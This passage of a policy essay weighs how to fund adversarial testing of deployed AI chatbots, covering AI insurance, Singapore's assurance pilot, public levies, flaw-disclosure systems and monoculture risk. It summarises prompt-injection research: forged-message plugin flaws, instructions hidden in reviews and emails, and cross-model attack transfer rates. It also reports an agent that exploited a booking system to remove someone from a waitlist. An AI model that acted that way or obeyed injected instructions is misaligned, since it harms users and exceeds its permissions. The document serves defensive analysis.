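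Several firms now sell insurance designed for AI. Armilla raised its maximum coverage limit to $25 million in January 2026, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, launched an AI liability product for small businesses in March. Published prices are much harder to find than limits. Trout, who works for AIUC, and colleagues call such products expensive, hard to get and often narrow.

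It is also hard to tell what the products would pay for. Leung and colleagues found that AIUC seemed to cover 44 of the 55 threats, but they relied on its public marketing claims, not contracts, and treat such counts as upper limits. In a companion study of 3,054 reported incidents, they found little relation between what insurers advertise and what goes wrong. Seven products covered model drift, in which a model gets worse as the world changes, but they found no recorded incidents of it. Only three products covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

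Premium discounts alone are unlikely to cover the cost of an adversarial test at a small firm. Cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25 percent for excellent security. If the travel agency paid $3,000 a year for cover, the full discount would save it $750, far less than the $10,000 cost of the test in the earlier example. A plugin vendor with a $100,000 premium would save $25,000, half the cost of a $50,000 test.

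### Certification tied to adversarial tests

AIUC also publishes a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, which links insurance to testing. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC helps an applicant fix gaps in its practices, then tests its system for problems such as prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe use of tools. An independent audit follows. Trout and colleagues, who disclose that three of them work for AIUC, say that certified companies must reach minimum scores in quarterly tests, and that the other three standards they compare set no minimum scores. Other firms, including the British standards body BSI, offer the certificate too.

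ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, was the first company to get insurance backed by AIUC-1, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. The policy covers what those agents do when ElevenLabs' customers deploy them. This is close to what a travel agency needs from its plugin vendor, but ElevenLabs is worth $11 billion, far more than most plugin vendors. Certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks, but that number doesn't show whether the attacks adapt to a particular customer's tools and data.

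AIUC's founder, Rune Kvist, argues for outside testers by analogy with cars. "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing," he told Fortune (2025). Carmakers do crash-test their own cars, but buyers have good reason to trust an independent score more.

AIUC's independence depends partly on who pays the claims. Leung and colleagues classify AIUC, Armilla and Testudo as managing general agents, which sell and price policies on behalf of insurers. The insurers usually bear most of the losses. A lenient test could therefore bring AIUC business now and cost the insurers money later, although they would probably withdraw if claims grew too high. AIUC still has more incentive to test carefully than an auditor with no stake in the result, but less than if it paid for whatever it missed.

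### When one model fails everywhere

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 4,000 chatbots, each with a 1 percent chance of a $50,000 loss in a year. It expects 40 claims costing a total of $2 million. If the losses are independent, it will very rarely get more than 60 claims, so it needs only a modest reserve.

Now suppose all the losses come from one shared flaw, which has a 1 percent chance of causing trouble in any year. The expected cost is still $2 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $200 million in a bad one. If keeping $200 million available costs the insurer 8 percent a year, that adds $16 million to its annual costs. The cost per customer rises from $500 to $4,500, and many customers would go without insurance.

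Three providers supply more than 80 percent of the market for business use of foundation models through APIs, according to Trout and colleagues. Businesses can reduce the risk from a provider's failure by keeping a second provider's model ready, and providers can often repair flaws quickly. But Leung and colleagues found no public insurance product that covers one provider's failure across many insured firms.

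Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by the underlying model for now. That would keep insurers solvent, but it would also remove their reason to pay for testing the model. The exclusion would also be hard to apply. If the agency's chatbot invents a refund policy, the insurer may have to run the same question through the bare model, then check the agency's instructions and the documents the chatbot consulted. If the agency kept no logs, even a small claim could lead to a long dispute.

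Plugins raise a similar problem on a smaller scale. The insurer that covered 600 of the 3,000 websites had enough at stake to pay for a test, but it could also receive 600 claims at once if the test missed something. It could limit its share of any one plugin's users, but then it would have less reason to test the plugin.

### Little data, and the record of cyber insurance

Armilla and AIUC had each been selling AI liability cover for less than two years when Leung and colleagues examined them, and none of the AI products they studied had a published record of claims. Even good records would soon be out of date, because models and attacks keep changing. Trout and colleagues think tests can make up for part of the missing data, since they measure the current system rather than last year's. They point out that nuclear insurers, with very little data, once estimated the chance of a serious accident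 at about 1 in 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report of the time put it at 1 in 20,000. No one yet knows whether red-team results predict claims for chatbots.

After about three decades of cyber insurance, the evidence on whether insurers make their customers safer is mixed. *Cyber Insurance for Cyber Resilience* (2023) cites several models in which insurance lowers the security of connected systems. Insured firms have less to lose, so insurers need to check what they do. But *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) found only one known case of an insurer refusing cover because a customer hadn't followed the security practices in its contract, and concluded that most insurers probably never audit. An underwriter interviewed for *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020) was concerned that a client's risk can change a great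 deal before renewal without the insurer knowing.

Competition makes it harder for insurers to enforce conditions, because a customer who dislikes one can often find an insurer that doesn't require it. Trout and colleagues think insurers might have reduced the surge in ransomware in 2020 and 2021 if they had agreed earlier to require basic protections such as multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in.

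In a German survey that Trout and colleagues cite, cyber losses rose by about 70 percent over four years at insured businesses, compared with about 250 percent across the economy, though the insured firms may have been more careful to begin with. The best quarter of American cyber insurers also pay out a much smaller share of their premiums in claims than the rest do. Trout and colleagues credit this partly to the insurers' security requirements and advice, but an insurer can get the same result by turning away risky customers, which doesn't make those customers any safer.

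An AI insurer would also need different checks. Kenneally examined 357 reported AI incidents and judged that standard cyber security measures would have made no real difference in 329 of them. A password check, for example, would not have stopped the travel agency's chatbot from wrongly canceling the trip, because the chatbot was allowed into the booking system.

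## The case for pooled and public money

An insurer or a plugin vendor pays for a test only when its own savings exceed the price. For the same reason, the model provider in the earlier invented example bought only two of the five worthwhile test campaigns. A pooled fund financed by firms or taxpayers could buy the other three because it counts the savings of all 4,000 deployers.

Supporters of pooling see knowledge of a shared flaw as a public good. Once someone discovers that the model follows instructions hidden in PDF files, others don't have to rediscover it. Governments pay for weather forecasts for much the same reason.

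Small firms lack expertise as well as money. The travel agency would have to choose a tester, decide what to test and judge the report, while a fund that buys tests every week could employ people who know how to do this. In remarks published in AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, Nicolas Miailhe of PRISM Eval, a testing company, complained of "too much headache over the cost and complexity" for firms without AI expertise or large security budgets. PRISM Eval would gain from more testing, but the British survey of small firms' security gives similar reasons for concern.

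### Singapore's pilot

Singapore has gone unusually far in organizing tests of ordinary applications. In February 2025 a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), and its nonprofit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. By May they had brought together 16 specialist testing firms and 17 organizations that had built or deployed AI applications. About half of the 33 were based in Singapore, and the applications came from 10 industries.

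AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* lists five ground rules:

- The application had to use at least one large language model or a similar model that also handles images or sound.
- It had to be live or on its way to going live.
- The test had to be technical, not a check of the company's procedures.
- It had to cover the whole application, not just the foundation model.
- An outside organization had to carry it out.

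IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the results.

Few of the participants resembled a six-person travel agency, as they included Changi Airport, a hospital and several banks. Only five of the applications served people outside the organization. Five came from firms that planned to supply them to business clients, so those firms are in much the same position as a plugin vendor.

The pilot's main finding was that the right test depends on context (AI Verify Foundation, 2025). Testers rarely used off-the-shelf questions except to look for offensive content. They red-teamed seven applications and had to adapt the attacks to each one. For a customer-service chatbot in Malaysia, the testing firm AIDX wrote attacks based on local religious, racial and cultural sensitivities. Another tester, Advai, improved its attacks on a scam-checking service once it knew how the software passed work from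 one step to the next. Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or creating suitable test data.

Testers also needed human experts at every stage, from choosing the risks to interpreting the results. A standard measure might give equal weight to every fact in a medical summary, but a doctor knows that the wrong number of polyps can make a colonoscopy summary useless. Most testers used a language model to grade the answers, and people had to check its grading.

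Many of the tests took the deployer and tester a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. At an assumed $150 an hour, 50 to 100 hours would cost $7,500 to $15,000, which is close to the hypothetical $10,000 price of testing the travel agency's chatbot.

The organizers never saw the results, so the pilot is better evidence of how companies test than of how many flaws testing finds. The deployers chose which risks to test, and most chose inaccurate answers. Far fewer chose security or data leaks. A public funder that cared about the agency's customers might well have insisted on a test for leaked passport numbers.

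### Who paid the testers

Public money seems to have paid mostly for organizing the pilot rather than for the tests. At least some testers worked for free. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, an overview of the program that followed in July 2025, warns deployers that a tester may want payment if it has already done one free test. IMDA and the foundation charge nothing for guidance and introductions. The deployer and tester then set their own terms and have three months to finish the test and write a case study for publication.

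In 2025 the two organizations were "working towards" paying part of the testers' fees, partly depending on whether the testing took place in Singapore. AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* still used those words in late November 2026. Meanwhile, Xinhua's *Singapore sets aside 35 mln USD to help advanced manufacturers adopt AI* (2026) reports a three-year program that funds AI adoption by small and medium-sized manufacturers. Subsidizing adoption but not testing will probably lead to more untested deployments.

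The pilot did lead to free guidance. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is a voluntary guide to testing for five risks: made-up or inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and adversarial prompts. IMDA recommends public tests for some common situations but sets no single passing mark, since a medical tool needs to be more accurate than a shop's chatbot. It recommends no ready-made test for data leaks, because the risk depends on which data an application can reach. The travel agency would therefore get the least help with testing for leaks of its passport scans, though the guide explains how to design such a test.

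A second kit, for AI agents, followed in October 2026. It covers which tools an agent used, what information it read and whether it respected its permissions. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that IMDA's chief executive used the launch to describe an agent that had tried to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed somebody else from the waitlist. The travel agency's chatbot could do something similar if it had permission to cancel any trip.

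On the same day, the foundation accredited its first five testing firms, all of which had taken part in the pilot. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* charges no fee, and the accreditation lasts 12 months. Accreditation shows the agency that a firm is competent to test for certain risks, but it does not fund the testing.

### Five ways to pay

A government that wanted to fund the tests themselves could raise and spend the money in several ways.

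| Method | Who bears the cost | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Levy on model revenue | Providers, or their customers through higher prices | Nothing in particular, unless safer providers pay a lower rate |
| User fee for each review | The company that submits a product, or its customers | Careful preparation, if a second review costs extra |
| Voucher for small firms | Taxpayers, plus the firm for any remainder | Ordering a test, whether or not the firm acts on it |
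| Free public test tool | Taxpayers for writing it, users for running it | Testing by firms that have somebody able to run it |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Cooperation by providers, which get free tests |

A levy on revenue could raise a lot of money at a low rate. At 0.1 percent, a provider with $10 billion in annual revenue would pay $10 million a year, enough for 50 campaigns at $200,000 each. If the provider passed the whole levy on to its customers, an agency that spends $480 a year on the model would pay 48 cents more.

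Since April 2025, British gambling operators have had to pay a levy of between 0.1 and 1.1 percent of what they keep after paying out winnings. The money funds research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm. The levy replaced a system of voluntary donations, under which some operators gave as little as £1. A similar levy on AI providers would end free riding among them, but it would collect almost nothing from the makers of free open-weight models. Charging the companies that host those models would raise some of the missing money.

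**User fees** have helped fund drug reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration since 1992. In fiscal year 2025, a company paid about $4.3 million to submit an application with clinical data, on top of the cost of its own trials. Small companies can get the fee waived for their first application. A similar system for AI could make providers pay for their own red-teaming and for public testers to check it.

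The fees let the FDA hire more reviewers, and typical approval times for standard drugs roughly halved between 1993 and 2001. But the FDA accepted deadlines in return for the money. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline had more safety problems later, a finding the FDA disputed. A fee for each new model might also tempt providers to call a new model an update. A fee based on use would avoid that but would differ little from a levy.

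Vouchers let small firms choose their own testers. DSIT's *Flexible AI Upskilling Fund pilot*, a £7.4 million British scheme, offered to pay up to half the cost of AI training for small professional firms. In 2015, Britain offered small firms vouchers of up to £5,000 for cyber security advice from a £1 million budget, enough for 200 firms at the full amount.

A half-price voucher would not persuade the travel agency to test. The $10,000 test saves it only $1,500, so it would need a voucher for more than $8,500. A voucher that large could still be good value for the public, because the test also saves the agency's customers $12,000. But funding such vouchers for 4,000 deployers would cost at least $34 million, compared with $1 million for the five campaigns on the shared model. Under a sensible scheme, applicants would first remove data and permissions they don't need, such as the agency's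 passport scans.

A free tool costs about the same to write whether ten firms use it or ten thousand. The AI Verify Foundation offers one called Project Moonshot. Its *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* shows how to choose a risk and a number of prompts and get a grade from A to E. The user needs an account with a model provider and has to pay for the model that grades the answers. This would be easy for a plugin vendor but probably not for the agency's owner. Since anyone can read an open-source test, a developer can also tune an application to pass it.

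Governments can also pay for better methods. Britain's AI Assurance Innovation Fund, announced in September 2025, will spend £11 million on research, pilots and prototypes, according to the OECD. The fund focuses on methods for highly capable systems, so small deployers may benefit only later.

Government institutes test models directly. Britain put an initial £100 million into the team that became its AI Security Institute. IMDA's *Singapore announces new AI Safety initiatives at the global AI Action Summit* (2025) describes how institutes from several countries jointly tested whether models' safeguards work in 10 languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. In a separate exercise, more than 350 people from nine countries tried to get four models to produce cultural stereotypes.

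Singapore's 2026 exercise on data leaks from applications found that, in some languages, a question as simple as "Do you know any special words?" could put an application's secrets at risk. IMDA (2026) suggests that the AI did not treat "special words" and "protected information" as equivalent. No single travel agency would pay to discover this, but every firm whose chatbot works in those languages could use the result.

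Unlike a commercial auditor, an institute doesn't lose clients when it reports a serious flaw. But where it has no legal right of access, it depends on providers to let it test models before release, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them.

### Why the findings have to be shared

Suppose two public funds each buy a $200,000 campaign on the model in the earlier example. The first campaign prevents $6 million in losses. If the second fund knows what the first one found, it can look elsewhere and prevent another $3 million. If it repeats the same attacks, it prevents no further losses. If neither fund tells the provider what it found, the 4,000 deployers remain exposed and neither campaign prevents any losses.

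Singapore's sandbox keeps test results confidential between the deployer and the tester. This probably makes companies more willing to take part, but another customer of the same plugin may never hear about a flaw. The sandbox mostly shares testing methods. IMDA had a similar aim when it tested Singapore Airlines' search assistant with the airline and the testing firm Resaro. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* presents their approach as a reference for testers of similar applications. This saves the next tester some work but doesn't fix the flaws in any company's chatbot.

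A fund could get around this by writing two rules into its contracts. The tester would have to report any shared flaw to every company able to fix it. The tester would report the agency's own mistakes only to the agency, since publishing them would mostly help attackers.

Reporting a shared flaw is hard because the same attack may work on models from several providers. In 2025, Shayne Longpre of MIT and co-authors argued for coordinated disclosure of AI flaws, saying that the existing channels were neither streamlined nor compatible with one another. They favored a broad definition of a flaw that covers security holes, safety problems and other unwanted effects.

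A follow-up paper, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organizations and incident databases. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. The paper found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. Someone who finds a flaw in three providers' models may therefore have to fill in three different forms. If they report it to only one provider, the other two may never find out.

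Longpre and colleagues built a single form to replace this work. The person filing it first states whether the flaw has caused harm, whether a malicious person could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to submit as evidence. Only six fields are required. The system then suggests recipients and can send the same report to several developers, incident databases and coordinators such as CERT, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that handles software flaws. Several of these organizations have committed to connect to it.

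Security researchers have tried early versions of the form on real flaws, which helped to improve it, but nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Longpre and colleagues also leave the problem of flaws that spread through the AI supply chain to future work. This is a significant gap for the travel agency, because its plugin vendor and the vendor's other customers may need the warning as much as the model provider does. A fund could pay people to trace those connections and check the reports, which a free reporting form can't do.

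### Public money for profitable companies

It seems unfair to ask taxpayers to pay to find flaws in products that earn their makers billions. It might also be wasteful if the makers canceled their own red-teaming campaigns in response.

A levy addresses the complaint about fairness but not the one about waste, because a provider that has already paid the levy has even less reason to pay for its own tests. Before starting its tests, the fund could require evidence that the provider had done its own, and it could charge the provider for any flaw those earlier tests should have caught. Public money is easier to justify for open-weight models with no paying customers, for research into test methods, and for tests that mainly protect the customers of small firms. Some companies already pool money for open-source software on similar grounds.

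### Agencies that move slowly

Singapore's record partly supports critics of public agencies. The pilot took only about three months from launch to published findings. But the first starter kit was not finalized until January 2026, and the one for agents came nine months later, by which time agents had already broken into real companies' systems. The promised funding for testers' fees was still pending more than a year after the sandbox opened.

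An agency can avoid some of the delay by signing standing contracts with accredited testing firms, agreeing on prices in advance and having them send a tester whenever a widely used model or plugin changes. But there are not many such firms. The AI Verify Foundation describes the supply of technical testing services as "nascent", and a large fund could drive up prices before new testers had time to train. The agency would do better to start small and publish a multi-year budget, so that testing firms could hire with some confidence.

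### Lists that attackers can read

A public list of flaws could help criminals who would never have found them on their own. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would be a target for attackers. Their system therefore keeps no copy of a report by default, and the person who found the flaw decides who receives the report.

An older compromise in software security is to report a flaw first to the company that can fix it and later to the public. CERT normally waits 45 days before disclosing a flaw publicly. Without a deadline, the company may delay acting on the report. In a 2010 study of software vendors, Ashish Arora and colleagues found that disclosure made a vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

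The compromise fits AI less well, because a provider often can't stop an attack completely or replace old copies of an open-weight model. An attack that no longer works on one model might still work on a rival's, so 45 days may be too short when several providers have to respond.

Sharing within a closed group is safer. In October 2026 Singapore set up a taskforce of more than 20 leaders and experts from telecommunications, media, cyber security and AI, who will share information about new attack techniques, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). A travel agency is unlikely to get a seat in such a group, but it only needs its plugin vendor to tell it to stop accepting PDF files until the repair is ready. It can do that without knowing the attacker's exact prompt.

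## Are the flaws in the shared model or in each deployment?

A warning about one travel agency's chatbot helps other businesses only if their chatbots have the same flaw. If shared flaws cause most of the harm, it makes sense to pay for testing once, upstream of the deployers, but if local flaws cause most of it, somebody has to pay for thousands of separate tests.

Nobody has measured what share of flaws are in the shared model and what share are in each deployment. The evidence suggests that flaws shared across deployments are common, but that many are in plugins and hosting services rather than in the model.

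### Three layers of a website chatbot

Kaya and colleagues come closest to separating flaws in the shared model from flaws in each deployment. They built a simulation of the main functions of the 17 plugins they studied, in which they could vary the model, the plugin's behavior and the website's instructions. The number of websites with one of these plugins grew from 10,417 in August 2024 to 17,474 in April 2025.

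Providers train leading models to give the most weight to the developer's instructions, less to a visitor's messages, and the least to text from tools and websites. This protection works only if the plugin correctly labels the source of each piece of text. The eight plugins with the forged-message flaw let visitors supply text with the wrong label. Seven plugins also gave text copied from the website the same rank as the developer's instructions.

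The researchers tried to make chatbots do unauthorized tasks, such as writing code for a stranger. These attempts succeeded in 25 to 100 percent of cases with the wrong labels, depending on the setup, and in 0 to 25 percent with the right labels.

The website's own instructions also affected how often attacks succeeded. Across five OpenAI models, attacks disguised as the developer's instructions succeeded 98 percent of the time against basic instructions, 62 percent against stricter ones, and 24 percent against ones that specifically banned programming. Attacks sent as ordinary visitor messages never succeeded on these models, even against the basic instructions. So the plugin vendor could do more by fixing its code than the website owner could by writing better instructions.

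The results were different when the researchers tried to make a chatbot misuse a tool that sends notifications to staff. Stricter general instructions didn't help, but the choice of model mattered a great deal. With ordinary visitor messages, the attack almost never worked on OpenAI's models, worked in 33 to 40 percent of trials on Anthropic's, and worked every time on Google's. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, so the ranking may well have changed. A plugin vendor could also reduce this risk, because rewriting the tool's own instructions cut the attack's success rates by 40 to 75 percent.

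Some settings that look specific to one deployment are shared. Researchers obtained the instructions of 219 chatbots that used the most popular plugin, and 76 percent of these instructions were minor variations on standard templates. If a template is weak, its author can improve it for every new customer, but existing customers may keep the old text.

The study is weaker evidence about flaws in individual deployments because the researchers set out to examine plugins. They did not attack tools that website owners had built themselves, since that would have meant intrusive tests on real businesses, and they left out more expensive platforms such as Zendesk and Intercom. But they did come across chatbots that disclosed email addresses and past customer-service conversations, which the owners had presumably uploaded without removing private details.

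In April 2025, only 144 of the roughly 7,600 websites with the most popular plugin had connected a tool to their chatbot, and 42 of those used a custom tool, for example to track orders. The plugin had offered tools for only about two months, so more websites have probably connected them since. A chatbot can't cancel the wrong person's trip without a tool, so local flaws have probably become more important too.

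### One repair for 7,600 websites

Kaya and colleagues reported the forged-message flaw to all eight vendors in October 2024, and four replied within three days. By December, the vendor of the most popular plugin had fixed the flaw by moving the record of each conversation to its own server.

The other seven plugins were on about 5,700 websites in April 2025. One vendor said some customers' workflows relied on modifying messages, so it only added a warning to its logs. The rest had not fixed the flaw when the study came out. The researchers also told the vendors of the two most popular plugins about the danger from customer reviews, and neither acted.

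A website owner could do little about the forged-message flaw except change plugins. The owner can deal with the danger from reviews more easily, by keeping them out of what the chatbot reads. The researchers built a program that finds such text for about five cents a page, or $10 for a shop with 200 pages. A vendor could build this into its plugin, but a shop owner would first have to know about the problem.

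### Attacks that carry over

The best evidence on whether one attack works in many places comes from a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They hid instructions in material such as emails and web pages to try to make an AI agent do something harmful without revealing it to the user. Between 0.5 and 8.5 percent of attempts succeeded, depending on the model.

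The researchers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had beaten the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on the others, depending on the model. Attacks on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the competition's 41 scenarios and on nine models.

This suggests that some weaknesses extend beyond a single model. A company that pays for a difficult test of its own model may discover something useful to its rivals' customers, which strengthens the case for pooling some of the money. But participants could reuse tricks that had worked elsewhere, so the results may overstate how naturally attacks carry over between models. The widely successful attacks fell into five groups, and four people wrote all the attacks in four of those groups.

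The setting still mattered, because the methods that worked best against coding agents mostly differed from those that worked best against agents that use business tools. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios in the main part of the competition, but Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13. A travel agency therefore can't tell from a model's average score how well its own chatbot would resist attacks.

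A low success rate isn't very reassuring either. At 0.5 percent per attempt, an attacker with 500 independent attempts has about a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers an earlier public competition, reports success rates near 100 percent across varied models and scenarios. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because a rate per attempt doesn't show whether a persistent attacker will eventually succeed.

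But providers can make a big difference. When Dziemian and colleagues tried their collection of attacks on two Google models, 45 percent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Deployers that switched to the newer model got much of this protection without commissioning a test. Because some attacks still worked, there is also reason to limit what a chatbot can do, and the researchers call for such defenses in the systems built around models.

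### What Microsoft's red team found

Microsoft's experience supports testing whole applications. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, applications that run on the same model can be open to very different attacks. For example, an input filter in the finished product may block an attack that works on the model alone. The product may also have weaknesses that the model does not.

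One AI service used an outdated program to process videos. An attacker could have uploaded a malicious video and reached the service's internal systems, even if the service had used a better model. The developers updated the program and isolated it from the network.

The red team often found that attacks worked best when they combined weaknesses in the model with weaknesses in the software around it. It recommends improving both to defend against prompt injection. It also advises developers to assume that a model reading untrusted text could produce any output, including any private information it can access. This is a good reason for the travel agency to delete the passport scans, even if the provider says its latest model resists attacks.

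Microsoft's account describes lessons and five cases but doesn't count how many flaws were in the model and how many were in the deployment. Its products also differ from a small firm's chatbot. Microsoft has engineers who can repair the surrounding software, and it controls the model for some products. The agency would have to send most findings of this kind to other companies.

### When one vendor's problem reaches many customers

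In November 2025 the security firm Varonis found a flaw in Dialogflow CX, a Google service that companies use to build customer-service chatbots. Someone who compromised one chatbot could read its conversations, impersonate it, and sometimes interfere with other chatbots in the same project. Google took about seven months to fix the flaw, but the June 2026 fix protected every customer at once and required nothing from them, according to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026). Neither company found signs that criminals had used the flaw.

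In August 2025, criminals stole data from many customers of Drift, a sales chatbot from the company Salesloft. They used stolen access tokens, which let one program connect to another without a password, to copy data from the customers' Salesforce accounts. CyberScoop reported that Google knew of more than 700 organizations that might have been affected. According to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Salesloft and Salesforce stopped the thefts on August 20 by revoking all of Drift's tokens. By then the criminals had had at least ten days to copy data, and customers still had to look for passwords in the stolen data and change them.

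Fireworks AI, which hosts models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. It said that a "limited number" of accounts were affected, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. The damage depended partly on what each customer had entrusted to Fireworks:

- The note-taking company Notion lost chat transcripts from fewer than 1 percent of its customers' workspaces, as Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*, reports.
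- Uber confirmed that the breach affected thousands of drivers (Abdullahi (2026), in *Uber Driver Data Exposed in Fireworks AI Breach*). The attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's license data, and Uber's alerts never went off.
- The coding company Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from its coding agents. Some of those records contained further credentials, according to David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*.

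Fireworks had to secure its own systems, but each customer could have limited its losses by sharing less data or restricting its keys. Both the Drift and Fireworks cases involved stolen credentials, and a red team that only typed prompts into a chatbot probably would not have prevented either. A test of a shared vendor should therefore include its ordinary computer security.

Other vendors may have similar problems. Black Kite, a security company, found critical unpatched flaws at 34.2 percent of 18,160 AI companies, according to eSecurity Planet's *One in Three AI Suppliers Has Critical Unpatched Vulnerabilities* (2026). Black Kite has a commercial interest in such findings, and not every flaw at a supplier endangers its customers.

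News reports also make shared flaws look more important than they are. A breach that might affect 700 organizations gets a lot of attention, while a leak at a single travel agency may never become public.

### Monoculture

An attacker who finds a flaw in a shared component can use it against every deployment before anyone repairs the flaw. Security experts call many computers that run the same software a monoculture, the word for a farm planted with one variety of a crop, which a single disease can destroy. Researchers now apply the term to AI.

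In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that society can end up worse off when each user chooses the shared algorithm that looks best to them, because its errors happen together. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a related "component sharing hypothesis" from Bommasani and colleagues, that systems built from the same parts tend to exclude the same people.

Suppose ten travel agencies can choose between a plugin with a 1 percent chance of a serious failure each year and one with a 2 percent chance. If all ten choose the safer plugin, an average of 0.1 agencies will suffer a failure each year, and there is a 1 percent chance that all ten will fail together. If five choose each plugin and the plugins fail independently, the average rises to 0.15, but the chance that all ten fail in the same year drops to 0.02 percent. Each agency has good reason to choose the safer plugin,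 but the group might prefer some variety to reduce the risk of failing together, which also worries insurers.

Buying models from different companies may provide less variety than it seems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they process information in similar ways. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two highly capable models from different companies made more similar errors than two weak models from the same company. The experiment was about trading mistakes rather than security flaws, so it is only indirect evidence about chatbots.

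Training models on each other's answers may also spread weaknesses. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measure this by finding the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break a chosen share of a group of models. If k attacks are enough for a group of M models, the score is

k / M

A low score means a few attacks can break many models. The researchers tested eight models from five developers. Breaking all eight took an average of 5.4 attacks at first, 4.1 after further training on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and 3.8 after more training on answers from Claude Opus 4.6.

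Part of this drop could have come from the models becoming individually weaker rather than more alike. But in a separate group of ten small models, the group score for breaking 85 percent of them fell by 15 percent, while average individual robustness fell by only 5 percent. The attackers had full access to these models, which outsiders don't have with closed commercial chatbots, so the exact numbers may not apply to those.

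*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) cautions against condemning monoculture based on a quick comparison with farming. The paper is mainly about decisions such as hiring and lending, but the caution is useful here too. A farmer can't quickly make a whole field resistant to disease, whereas a provider that hosts its own model can change it for every customer at once. Variety would make it harder for one attack to reach everyone, but it would also add components to test and repair.

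The benefit of a shared repair depends on how it reaches customers. When a vendor runs the software on its own servers, one update fixes it for every customer. A plugin on a customer's website or a downloaded copy of an open-weight model may stay vulnerable until someone installs the new version. Sharing a component is safest when someone tests it regularly and can update every copy.

### The flaws by layer

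The layers overlap, since a deployer can often limit the damage from a flaw that only another company can fix.

| Layer | Example | Who can repair it | Reach of one repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Model obeys instructions hidden in text it reads | Model provider, usually only in part | All users of the updated model |
| Hosting service | Criminals steal the host's credentials | Host; each customer can also share less data | Customers of that host |
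| Plugin or chatbot platform | Plugin accepts forged messages | Plugin vendor | All its customers, once the update reaches them |
| Plugin and website together | Chatbot reads strangers' reviews | Vendor for everyone, or each website owner | All its customers, or one website |
| One deployment | Chatbot can cancel anyone's trip | Deployer | One deployment |

In most of these rows, a company other than the model provider can make the broadest fix. Making model providers pay for more red-teaming would help mainly with the first row, though it could also reduce the harm from hidden instructions in reviews. Someone would still have to test plugins and hosts, which many deployers share but which get much less attention.

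### How to measure the shares

Researchers could choose 200 deployments at random, get their owners' consent, and have testers attack each one thoroughly. Whenever an attack worked, the testers would repeat it on a copy of the deployment, changing only one layer each time. They might replace the model in one test, replace the plugin in the next, and reset the website's permissions to safe defaults in a third. They would also try the attack on the other 199 deployments.

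If an attack stops working when the testers replace the plugin, and succeeds on other websites with the original plugin, the flaw is probably the vendor's. If any of several changes would stop the attack, the researchers should record all of them, because more than one company could make the repair and one might be able to do it much more cheaply.

The result would depend on whether the researchers measure cases, distinct flaws or total harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they find 20 shared flaws that account for 240 cases across the 200 deployments, and another 60 local flaws that appear once each. Shared flaws make up 80 percent of the cases but only 25 percent of the distinct flaws. If each local case would do ten times as much harm as a shared one, shared flaws account for 29 percent of the total harm. Anyone deciding how to spend a testing budget would need to know the number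 of cases, the harm they would do, and the cost of finding and repairing each flaw.

The researchers could also apply the measure from Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues to deployments instead of models. If five attacks broke 160 of the 200 deployments, most deployments would have at least one widely shared weakness. If breaking that many took 120 attacks, the weaknesses would be much more specific to individual deployments. The researchers would still need the harm estimates, because a deployment broken by a shared attack may also have a worse flaw of its own.

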